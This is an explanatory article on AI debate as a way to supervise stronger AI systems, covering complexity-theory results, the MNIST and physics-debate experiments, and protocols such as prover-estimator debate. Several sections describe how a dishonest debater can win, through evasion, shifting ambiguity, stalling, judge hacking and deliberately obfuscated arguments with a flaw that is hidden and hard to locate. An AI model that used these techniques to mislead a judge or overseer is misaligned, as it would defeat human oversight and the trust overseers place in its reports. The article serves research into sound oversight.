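# Incentives and the division of investigative work in AI debate

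## What debate is and who does the investigating

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while at OpenAI. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue about the answer to a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. The debaters do most of the work of finding and testing the evidence, and the judge's verdict determines which of them earns the reward.

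The wider problem is called scalable oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) frames it as whether an overseer can evaluate and steer a more capable system using far fewer resources. The question matters because developers train AI systems largely by scoring their output and reinforcing whatever scores well. A program can do the scoring when a maths problem has a numerical answer or code comes with tests. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, describe a harder case, in which an AI agent carries out a whole research project in the quantitative social sciences. Such a project involves many choices with several plausible options. It also has unwritten requirements, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then reporting the most surprising one. Even an expert would have trouble judging the finished paper directly.

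Where no program can score the work, developers commonly ask people to rate it and train on the ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this training teaches a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. Debate is meant to give the same raters better material to judge. A similar method is already in use. Li and colleagues mention large-scale training for mathematical reasoning in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

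### The debate game

The simplest version of the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. The reward is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is exactly the other's loss, so each debater maximises its own probability of winning.

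The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as to choose the debater who said the most useful true thing. Debates take place during training. After training, the system can give its answer at step 2 without an opponent.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. A judge who stopped there would side with Bob, because Bali sounds warmer. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and a judge who stopped there would side with her. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could feel sure at any of these points and be wrong, so the game continues until one debater resigns because they see no further statement that would change the judge's mind.

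Each debater has to answer the opponent's last point rather than list every consideration, such as the beaches or the weather in February. A debater who changes course, for example by proposing Hawaii, concedes. Finding a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments is enough to win, however many others the opponent made. A debate therefore follows a single line through a very large tree of possible arguments. The judge reads only that line and treats it as evidence about the whole tree, because two strong opponents chose to argue along it. With idealised debaters, this lets a judge with modest computing power solve any problem in PSPACE, a very large class in complexity theory.

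### Why honesty is supposed to win

The method depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds, a debater who lies should expect the opponent to expose the lie and take the reward, so the best strategy for both is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Honesty by both debaters would then be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by changing strategy alone. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

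Their intuition for it comes from an informal game they played with human debaters, about a photograph the judge could not see. Alice says truthfully that it shows a cat and that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob has to claim it shows a dog, so he says the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs another lie, and each new lie has to fit a growing number of facts. Eventually they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, which Alice can reveal.

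Debate depends on that last move, where the argument ends in something the judge can see and neither side can fake. Where no such thing exists, the game gives little help. Two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows the judge the coin. The claim can also fail because of the judge. A person who already believes a falsehood may keep believing it however good the rebuttal is, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses the term "judge hacking" for AI systems that learn to exploit such biases. Finally, a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Irving and colleagues propose having copies of the same model play both sides to address this.

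To encourage honesty, debate gives two AI systems a zero-sum reward, so each has a reason to check the other's statements and expose false ones. Rewarding both systems whenever both are honest would require a definition of honesty to score against, and no one has one. Without it, two debaters who shared a reward could settle on statements that are consistent with each other but false.

### The pixel experiment

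The 2018 paper tested the game on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The debaters can see the image, but the judge cannot. One debater claims the true digit and the other a false one, and they take turns revealing single pixels until the judge has 4 or 6 of them. They cannot misreport a pixel, though the dishonest debater can pick pixels that mislead. The judge is a small neural network trained in advance to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen nonzero pixels. The debater whose digit it rates as more likely wins.

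Without a debate, this judge named the right digit 48.2% of the time from 4 random pixels and 59.4% of the time from 6. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest debater won on 85.2% of images with 4 pixels and 88.9% with 6.

Those pairs of figures are not quite comparable, because without debate the judge has to pick among ten digits, while in the debate it compares only two. On the other hand, the dishonest side was counted as the winner if any one of the nine possible false digits succeeded. In a second version of the game, which allows a fairer comparison, the dishonest debater does not name a digit in advance and wins if the judge picks any wrong digit. The honest debater then won 59.7% of the time with 4 pixels and 74.4% with 6. These results are still about 12 and 15 percentage points better than with random pixels, but roughly two thirds of the original gain with 4 pixels is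 gone, and half of the gain with 6. Making the dishonest debater commit to one digit therefore seems to matter at least as much as letting the opposing debaters choose the pixels.

It was particularly easy for a dishonest debater to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels, so an honest debater could not show a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink. Which lies succeed depends partly on which kinds of evidence the honest debater is allowed to show.

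This was a small experiment from 2018, with no language, human judge or trained debaters. A search program chose each pixel after trying 10,000 continuations against the judge itself, which comes close to perfect play in a game this simple. The experiment does isolate the value of a good search. The judge was the same network throughout and did no searching of its own, so its verdicts improved because the debaters chose which pixels it saw.

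### Four tasks

Investigative effort is the time, computation or money that goes into settling a question. It can be split into four tasks: finding evidence, checking claims, contesting the other side, and deciding when to stop. In the pixel game, the debaters found evidence and contested the other side. Nobody had to check a revealed pixel, because it could not be false, and the game ended after a fixed number of turns.

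In direct review, such as ordinary rating in RLHF, the judge looks at an answer and rules on it. The judge does all the investigating, and nobody argues the opposite case.

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate, to find out how much the second debater contributes. The judge sees two possible answers and talks with a single expert, the consultant. The experimenters tell the consultant to defend one of the answers, which is correct half of the time. The judge asks questions, reads the replies and chooses when to end the session.

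Debates differ in how they divide the work. In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, the debaters have read a story and the judge has not, so much of what the debaters contribute is finding the right passages to quote. The judge also decides when to stop, and loses a little of the final score with each extra round. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the judge sees both the problem and the proposed answer, so the main task left is checking the answer. The paper uses proposer-critic debate, in which one model gives an answer and another agrees or disagrees with it. Both models can win or both can lose, so the reward is not zero-sum, and if the critic agrees, there is no contest.

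Courts have long had to allocate the same tasks, and lawyers distinguish two models by who runs the investigation. In the adversarial model, opposing parties investigate and present the case to a passive judge or jury. Findley (2012), in *Adversarial Inquisitions*, includes the parties' motive in his definition: they search for evidence, present their versions of it and challenge each other's because they want to win. In the inquisitorial model, a neutral official whose only interest is finding the truth directs the investigation and develops the evidence, and the parties play a less direct role. Article 81 of the French Code of Criminal Procedure comes close to the pure form of this model. In the English text from French Business Law, it directs an investigating judge to carry out whatever lawful acts he or she considers useful for establishing the truth.

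The table shows who does what under each arrangement.

| Task | Direct review | Consultancy | Debate | Adversarial trial | Inquisitorial trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding evidence | Judge | Consultant, for the assigned answer; the judge has to ask for the rest | Both debaters | Both parties | Neutral official |
| Checking claims | Judge | Judge | Opposing debater first, then the judge on what remains in dispute | Opposing party first, then the judge or jury | Neutral official |
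| Contesting the other side | Nobody | Nobody, except the judge through questions | Opposing debater | Opposing party | The parties, in a smaller role |
| Deciding when to stop | Judge | Judge | A debater who resigns, a fixed limit or the judge, depending on the rules | Each party, for its own investigation | Neutral official |

The two trial columns describe models that no country fits exactly. *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) places legal systems on a spectrum, with Germany and France towards the inquisitorial end and the United States and the United Kingdom towards the adversarial end. An official French report on Vie publique, a government information site, says that hardly any criminal system is still "chemically pure" and that fewer than 3% of French investigations go through an investigating judge. Cavallini and Cirillo (2025) argue that the two systems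 are not mutually exclusive in civil cases either.

Even the definitions of "adversarial" and "inquisitorial" are in dispute. In *McNeil v. Wisconsin* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that a system is adversarial if the judge does not investigate but decides on the facts and arguments that the parties bring. In *Anti-Inquisitorialism*, Sklansky (2009) observes that by this test the investigative stage of any criminal system, including the American one, must be inquisitorial. He also shows that the Court has used other tests in other cases, such as whether a system relies on confessions or trusts professional fact-finders. The table follows Findley's version because the distinction that bears on debate is who investigates and with what motive.

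### Why consultancy is not an inquisitorial procedure

The contrast between debate and consultancy only superficially matches the one between adversarial and inquisitorial trials. Consultancy, like an inquisitorial trial, puts a single expert in charge of the evidence, but an inquisitorial magistrate has no side, while a consultant always does. Half of the time it is the wrong side, so in those sessions the only person with access to the evidence is trying to mislead the judge.

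The work also falls on different people. A magistrate gathers the evidence on both sides and puts it on the record. In consultancy, as Michael and colleagues note, the judge alone must draw out the truth, guessing what the consultant has left out and asking for it without having seen the source. They designed this baseline as a worst case of RLHF, in which an unreliable expert faces a rater who has no help. Everyday use of AI is similar. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

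A milder version, open consultancy, lets the expert argue for the answer it chose. Elasky and colleagues prefer it as a baseline because having to defend an answer it would not endorse handicaps the expert. But the expert is still defending an answer without an opponent.

A closer AI counterpart to the magistrate would be a system that investigates both answers and reports whatever it finds. Michael and colleagues explain that developers cannot simply assign an AI this role because it would need a direct incentive to seek the truth. If anyone knew how to provide that incentive, there would be no oversight problem for debate to solve.

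## Theory: how much the judge has to read

Most formal results on debate come from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. These results replace the human judge with a simple program and describe which problems it could decide with the help of two competing debaters. The program must run in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

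### Debate and PSPACE

Irving and colleagues reach their theorem in stages. A polynomial-time judge working alone can answer only questions in the class P. If an AI system proposes a solution for the judge to check, the range widens to NP, which includes puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify. Irving and colleagues compare this stage to ordinary reinforcement learning. Letting an opponent reply widens the range again, as does each further reply. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate covers PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

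In symbols, for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge H such that the correct answer to a question q is "yes" exactly when

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1.

This means Alice has a first statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a second statement, and so on until the judge accepts. Under optimal play, Alice always finds such a statement if one exists, and if none exists, Bob always finds a reply that defeats her, so the verdict is always correct.

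One example is counting the primes among numbers with up to n binary digits. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in two, Bob again picks the false part, and after about n rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add and subtract counts, then check whether that number is prime.

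For numbers of up to 100 binary digits, this takes about 100 rounds. But Alice has to know the counts, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, which here is 2^50, or about a quadrillion. Bob also needs reliable counts to know which half is false. The theorem doesn't account for this work because it assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power and restricts only the judge. It therefore puts no limit on how much computation the debaters need. Li and colleagues add that finding a false sub-claim may take far more computation than producing it, which is the difficulty behind obfuscated arguments.

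Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect practical AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. They conclude from the result that the judge's limits need not, in principle, restrict what the debaters can be trained to do.

### The single-step challenge

A polynomial-time judge might still have a lot to read. If a debate's length grew with the square of the question's length, a 1,000-character question would lead to a debate of a million characters. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) work out how little of the debate the judge could read and still decide correctly.

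The debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem is the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect to guarantee that an honest debater can always win. The bits can come from the debate or from the question itself, and the judge can choose each bit after seeing the previous ones. The measure doesn't count the length of the debate, and it assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

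Their main tool is the single-step challenge, which the theory papers call cross-examination. It treats a computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each take two bits and produce one. An AND gate, for example, produces 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Everyone knows how the circuit is wired. Suppose Alice claims that its final output is 0 and Bob claims that it is 1:

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
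2. Bob accepts her list or points to one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. If her own list ends in 1, he can point to the final gate.
3. The judge reads which gate Bob chose, then the output that Alice gave for it and its two inputs.
4. Bob wins if that gate is wrong or if it is the final gate and its output is 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

If the true output is 1, any list Alice writes that ends in 0 must contain at least one mistake, because a list with every gate correct would end in 1. If the true output is 0 and she is honest, Bob has no mistake to point to, and he loses if he makes a false accusation. Identifying one of the s gates takes log₂(s) bits, and the three values add 3 bits, for a total of log₂(s) + 3.

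The same paper describes another method, adapted from the Karchmer-Wigderson game in communication complexity. The debaters trace a path from the final gate back to the question, taking turns to choose which input to follow, and the judge reads every choice. The amount the judge reads therefore depends on the circuit's depth, the number of gates on its longest path. For a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000, the judge would read up to 1,001 bits, compared with 23 for the single-step challenge.

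### Where the effort goes

For a computation of 2^20 gates (1,048,576), the judge reads at most 20 bits to find the disputed gate and 3 bits to check it. The table shows how each party's work changes as the computation grows.

| Gates | Bits the judge reads | Values Alice writes | Gates Bob may have to recompute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^10 | 13 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 2^20 | 23 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
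| 2^40 | 43 | About 1.1 trillion | About 1.1 trillion |

Doubling the computation adds one bit to the judge's reading but doubles the work of both debaters. A judge working alone would have to evaluate all 1,048,576 gates. In the debate, the judge evaluates only one, but Alice evaluates all of them and Bob may have to do so again to find a mistake. The debate therefore roughly doubles the total computation.

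Bob does nearly all the checking. If he accepts a false list because he did not look carefully, the judge has no reason to look either, and Alice wins. The judge's 23 bits suffice only if Bob has a strong enough incentive to search the other million.

### Why a logarithmic number of bits is enough

Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the method from single circuits to every problem that debate can decide, by applying the challenge to the judge's work. The debaters first hold a full debate, as in the PSPACE theorem. Alice then writes out, gate by gate, how the judge's program would process the transcript and reach a verdict, and Bob points to one alleged error. If the program corresponds to a circuit of m gates, the judge reads at most log₂(m) + 3 bits. Since m is at most a fixed power of the question's length n, this is O(log n), meaning at most a fixed multiple of log n plus a constant.

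The converse also holds. Across all possible debates, a judge who reads at most ℓ bits can look at fewer than 2^ℓ different places. When ℓ is a constant multiple of log n, this number is polynomial in n. The debaters can then skip any round the judge would never look at, and a table of polynomial size can list where the judge looks next, given the bits read so far.

The two directions together give the main theorem, that the problems a judge can decide by reading O(log n) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. The "/poly" means that the program may also use a polynomial-size table that must be the same for all questions of a given length.

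Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an input of a million bits, for which they say the judge needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That is too low as a general estimate because it leaves out the constant factor hidden in O(log n), which depends on the problem. If the judge's program took n^3 gates, for example, the judge would have to read about 63 bits, which is still very little.

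A judge must read at least about twenty bits to decide any problem whose answer can depend on every bit of a million-bit input. One such problem is parity, or whether the number of 1s is odd, since changing any bit changes the answer. If the judge would never read a particular bit in any debate, changing that bit could not change the verdict. The places the judge might look must therefore include all n bits of the input, which requires reading at least log₂(n) bits in the worst case. A judge who chooses at random where to look, and may be wrong up to a third of the time, must still read at least log₂(n) − 3 bits.

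Proving that a particular problem needs much more than this would be hard. If an efficiently solvable problem needed log₂(n) + 6 bits, any circuit for it would need at least 8n gates. The best lower bound anyone has proved for an explicit problem of this kind is about 5n, so proving that one needs log₂(n) + 6 bits would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

### Doubly-efficient debate

So far, every step has been a logic gate, which a judge can check mechanically, but questions such as whether a contract is fair or a study is sound require judgement. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) allows some steps of an argument to be questions that a person answers. It also requires that the honest debater be able to win with a polynomial amount of work, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. The method is called "doubly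 efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

In the simplest version, people always give the same answer to the same question. Alice writes out the whole argument, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks that step, consulting a person if it calls for human judgement. For an argument of T steps, each honest debater needs time proportional to about T log T. The number of human judgements stays constant as T grows. A human rater judging a long legal contract, for example, would see only a small, fixed number of its sentences.

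In practice, people disagree, so a second version has the debaters predict how often raters would answer "yes". The paper's example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Under the plan, Alice leaves out any study with a clear methodological flaw. When she excludes one, she quotes the relevant text and estimates, say, a 75% chance that a rater would agree the study is flawed. If Bob disputes her estimate, the question goes to human raters. Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

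If nobody disputes an estimate, the argument continues with an answer drawn at random using that probability. Alice cannot choose the answer herself, because a dishonest debater could choose a series of chance outcomes that each look plausible but are extremely unlikely together. Irving and colleagues had already noticed this problem and left it open. In the 2023 protocol, each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and the protocol adds the two and keeps the fractional part of the sum. The result is random as long as at least one debater chose honestly.

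The number of human ratings this version needs depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to small errors. Suppose changing every rater probability by up to one percentage point can change the probability of the final answer by at most K points. Then the number of ratings grows with K^2. In the worst case, K is as large as the number of steps, and the method saves nothing. When K stays fixed, the number of ratings does not grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be very large. With the constants in the published protocol and K = 1, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million ratings. The proof then guarantees only a 60% chance of the right verdict, so the debate must be repeated to raise that chance. A machine-checked version of the proof uses different constants, so 20 million is not a practical estimate.

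The debaters need human judgements too, since Alice has to answer every such question in her argument and Bob has to check her answers. They predict these judgements from what they learned in training, and only the judge's questions go to real people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that their model may overstate how accurately AI systems can make these predictions. The protocol saves human time only if the debaters can already predict people's answers almost exactly.

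Someone also has to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check, given enough time. If each claim rests on q sub-claims, and each of those on q more, then d levels produce q^d claims at the bottom. With 99 sub-claims per claim, three levels produce 970,299. Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate can decide such a case with one question to a person, but that working through the whole tree is usually infeasible. They also prove a lower bound on the total number of such questions that the honest opponent and the judge must ask, if asking is the only way to learn about human judgement. When errors in a few sub-claims can overturn the conclusion, this bound grows exponentially with the number of levels, no matter how few of the questions reach the judge.

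Some conclusions may have no such argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) point out that a very capable AI system might reach an answer in polynomial time by a process that no person could check in full, even with unlimited time. Their theorems do not cover these cases.

The theorems also leave out the work of finding the solution. In one version, Alice has to propose a research plan and justify it before carrying it out. The honest debater needs only polynomial work once it has the plan and the justification, but finding them could take far longer. Of the four investigative tasks, doubly-efficient debate limits the work of checking and contesting an argument, but not the work of finding one.

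### How far the assumptions hold

The logarithmic bound assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) list as an open question whether it would hold for more limited ones. The assumption matters for the harder problems in PSPACE, but not for the million-gate example, where both debaters can run the circuit. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that a debater may not be able to find a winning strategy even if one exists. They doubt that any AI system will solve the hardest cases of NP problems, let alone those in PSPACE. They think that when a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, appears to solve a very hard problem, it has probably learned regularities in the cases that occur in nature. If so, the debaters' main advantage over the judge would be knowledge, rather than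 the computing power that the PSPACE theorem concerns.

The earlier theory also assumes that the debaters know how the judge decides. Lechner and colleagues model debaters who have to learn this one verdict at a time. They construct problems that opposing debaters cannot learn to answer correctly but that cooperating debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes. These examples show that competition is not always the best way to train debaters, but they do not show how often it fails.

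A second assumption is that the judge never makes a mistake about the disputed step. The single-step challenge depends heavily on this assumption because one check decides the verdict. A low average error rate may not be enough, since a dishonest Alice can put her one false step where the judge is most likely to miss it, and a dishonest Bob can point to a correct step that looks wrong. The caffeine protocol allows for disagreement among raters, but if most of them share a mistake, their answer still counts as correct.

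Mistakes can also add up during training. Lechner and colleagues show that for some problems, debaters can learn with only d mistakes if the judge is always right, but make at least on the order of d × k mistakes if the judge gives k wrong verdicts. In ordinary online learning, where the system is shown a label after each attempt, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes, plus terms that matter less as k grows. This is a worst-case result, but it means an occasional wrong verdict can do much more damage in debate than a wrong label does in ordinary online learning.

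Irving and colleagues were already unsure whether people could check single steps reliably. They imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in which the debaters have narrowed their disagreement to one inference about "free functors". A judge who has never seen the term could still see that the conclusion follows if both debaters accept the premises. But they ask whether people are good at checking statements full of words they do not understand, and whether both the judge and the other debater might miss a hidden flaw.

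Some reasoning is also hard to divide into steps, because a conclusion may depend on weighing several kinds of evidence together. Irving and colleagues argue that narrowing the dispute to one point works perfectly when the evidence combines in a simple way, such as by addition, but they are unsure whether it gives the right result in general. When two people agree on every piece of evidence but weigh it differently, Bob may have no single false step to point to.

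Finally, the number of bits read is a poor measure of human effort. The 23 bits in the example do not include what the judge must already know about the circuit to tell which gates feed into the disputed one. They also do not include any human judgement, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) leave open how adding it would change the total. The 2023 paper and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) instead count the questions put to a person, which is closer to the actual effort. But they count every question equally, whether it is about a comma in a contract or the soundness of a clinical trial. The judge might have to read the whole trial report to give a one-bit answer to the second.

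## Theory: how much work each debater has to do

Most of the theorems about the judge's reading assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest debater can always find a flaw if there is one. That assumption caused problems when a team at OpenAI had people debate physics questions.

### The physics debates

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the debates they ran in the second half of 2019. Two people who understood a problem well stood in for AI systems. One was honest throughout and defended the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The judge, who knew less physics, had to pick the right answer. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little calculation. One is whether the water level goes down, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

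The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the transcript. They chose this target because they wanted honesty to have an obvious advantage, not one that only statistics could detect. In the early debates, the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. These debates did not work reliably, even with smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

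Much of the trouble came from dishonest debaters who ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered the debate away from the weak parts of their case. The team responded by making the debates recursive. In each round, each debater supports their position with two to four short claims and objects to the other's claims. If a debater disputes an objection, the next round can be about that objection alone. The judge decides the whole debate based on the final round, which should concern one narrow point.

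Narrow points turned out to be ambiguous. In one debate, a debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and water spills over the side of the tub. If "the iceberg" includes the air, its displacement does not increase. If it means only the ice, the displacement does increase, but it does not follow that water will spill. The debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked.

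To prevent this, the team let debaters question a copy of their opponent, taken at the moment the opponent made the statement. The copy does not know what happened later in the debate. If it settles on one meaning, the honest debater attacks the step that fails under that meaning. If several copies disagree, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Nobody can copy a person, so the human debaters went back to an earlier point in the debate whenever an answer surprised the opponent. Barnes and colleagues call this cross-examination, though later theory papers use that name for the single-step challenge. In theory, Barnes and colleagues' version extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and is probably larger, but only if the debaters have unlimited computing power.

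Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (December 2020), list further changes, including two to how debaters were scored. A dishonest debater could stall by repeatedly returning to the same question, so debaters had to give up a small part of their score to continue, and the debate ended when neither would. Rewarding wins also encouraged overconfidence. If a claim had a 98% chance of being true and the dishonest debater put it at 99.99%, that debater would win 98% of the time. The team therefore switched to a proper scoring rule, under which debaters get their highest average score by stating the probabilities they actually believe.

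These changes dealt with evasion, ambiguity and stalling, at least in theory. They did not help when the honest debater knew an argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

### Obfuscated arguments

An obfuscated argument is a long argument with a flaw somewhere that neither debater can feasibly locate. In an early case, Barnes played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She was confident that without friction they would squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle to argue that the pressure was higher in one pipe, and when she switched to the honest side, she was fairly sure this was wrong but could not say why. The rules at the time counted an argument as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it.

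A dishonest debater can also produce such arguments deliberately. Barnes and Christiano describe a method, which is easiest to see in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false. She then asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. She can defend either of them in the same way with another uncertain statement. After ten rounds of splitting, the full argument has 1,024 claims, and exactly one of them is false.

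Alice never has to write out all 1,024 claims, because the debate follows only one branch. She needs one uncertain statement per round, or ten in total, and she does not need to know where the flaw is. Bob has to pick the false half ten times in a row.

If an argument has 1,000 steps with one error at an unknown position, and Bob challenges a step at random, he finds the error in one debate out of 1,000 on average. In the other 999, the judge checks a true step and Alice wins, so training would reward her for a false conclusion 99.9% of the time.

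Bob could state his doubts instead of picking a step. If he gives each step a probability of 0.999 and treats the steps as independent, the probability that all 1,000 steps are true is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. That is low enough to distrust the conclusion, but no single estimate looks wrong. Almost any step the judge checks will be true, and a true step fits an estimate of 0.999 about as well as an estimate of 1.

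But a dishonest Bob can say the same about a sound argument. In both cases, the judge sees one debater vouch for a long argument and the other say that it contains an error but that he cannot point to it. False arguments can win by being obfuscated if the rules favour any argument that nobody has refuted, but long, correct arguments can lose if the rules give weight to doubts that nobody can pin down.

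More effort may not help either. RSA-2048 is a 2,048-bit number that a fast test shows to be composite, although no known method can feasibly find its factors. Alice can deny that it has any factors by picking a number X and claiming that there are none below X and none above it. If Bob could reliably tell which claim was false, he could repeat the process and factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work on a judge, because the honest debater could explain that checking the proof behind the test is much easier than factoring, so finding no error in the proof is stronger evidence than finding no factors.

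They found the physics arguments harder to tell apart. They believed they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. The honest arguments were long too. Two that they partly laid out each had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded. On the individual claims where these arguments ended, the debaters' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points (roughly 100% against 96%). The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which they considered unreasonable to expect.

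This evidence comes from a small group testing its own rules, and the group did not measure how often obfuscation succeeds. A reader asked in the comments on the post whether other experts could find the flaws, and the reply was that the team had not tested this systematically. Physics puzzles may also be unusually open to obfuscation, whereas a quotation can sometimes settle a point in a debate about a text.

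Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have limited computing power, debate can establish essentially only what they could verify themselves. In complexity terms, this reduces debate from PSPACE to MA, the class of problems where a proof of a "yes" answer is short enough for a randomised program to check in polynomial time. But debaters who can check every step could write out the whole argument and let a model trained to imitate a human judge look for errors.

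Doubly-efficient debate also has the debaters write everything out, which is often infeasible. When they can't, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains, they have to split the problem into parts and explore only some of them, which makes obfuscation possible again.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes a protocol in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. If Alice thinks an estimate is wrong, she has to say whether it is too high or too low. This description follows the July 2026 version, which corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

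A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. The more probable Bob considers Alice's answer, the larger her starting reward on average.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. This lets him say, for example, that exactly one of them is false without saying which.
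4. The protocol works out what these probabilities imply for the current claim and compares the result with Bob's earlier estimate. If Alice named the right direction, she gains the difference on average, and if she named the wrong one, she loses it. Bob gets the opposite.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim and Bob's estimate for it.
6. In the last round, the protocol compares Bob's estimate with a human judgement of the remaining claim.

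Suppose Bob puts a claim at 90%, but his probabilities for its parts imply only 60%. Alice has to say whether 90% is too high or too low before she sees the probabilities for the parts. If she said it was too high, she gains 0.3 on average, multiplied by the stakes for that round. The stakes rise each round, so an honest Alice who loses out early because Bob lies can more than make up for it when his estimates are finally checked against the truth.

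In the 1,000-step example, Alice could split her false claim into ten parts, then split one of those into ten, and so on for three rounds. Bob gives the whole claim a probability of 0 and says that exactly one of its ten parts is false, so he gives each part a probability of 0.9. In the next two rounds, he gives each part 0.99 and then 0.999. Each set of estimates is consistent with the one before, so Alice gains nothing from the comparisons.

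She ends up with a single step, which Bob says is true with probability 0.999. If she says this is too low, she gains 0.001 when the step is true and loses 0.999 when it is false. She has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having picked the false step, so her expected gain is zero. To profit, she would have to locate the flaw better than chance, so Bob wins even though neither of them knows where it is.

### What the protocol guarantees

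Let d be the number of levels of splitting, and let ρ measure how much small errors in the subclaims can affect the conclusion. The paper proves two results:

- Completeness: if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable enough for the chosen ρ, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average by being honest, whatever Bob does and however powerful he is. If these conditions hold for most questions rather than all, so does the guarantee.
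- Soundness: for any strategy Alice adopts, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to p/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here p is the share of questions she answers correctly, and η is an error term that Bob can shrink by computing more.

If Alice answers 70% of questions correctly, for example, she earns at most about 70% of the honest reward plus η. Training should therefore push her towards correct answers.

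The soundness result also limits how much work Bob must do relative to Alice. His strategy mostly calls Alice's strategy, and the number of calls grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where n is the length of the question and q is the number of subclaims per split. Bob therefore does not need to solve a problem that is intractable for Alice.

"Comparable effort" understates how far this bound on Bob's budget can exceed Alice's budget in practice. With ten subclaims per split, the factor 2^(3q) is already more than a billion. The error term also has to be smaller than the honest reward, or it could hide the difference between honest and dishonest play. With ρ = 4 and three levels, η must therefore be below 1/256, which contributes another factor of at least 65,536. These are upper bounds from a proof, and a trained model might need much less, but the proof does not show that Bob's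 budget can be close to Alice's.

The proof also doesn't show how to find Bob's strategy. It starts with uninformed estimates and repeatedly corrects them wherever Alice could tell them apart from the truth. Each correction requires the right answers, which would take exponential computing power to obtain. The proof shows that a sufficiently small Bob exists, but not whether training would find him.

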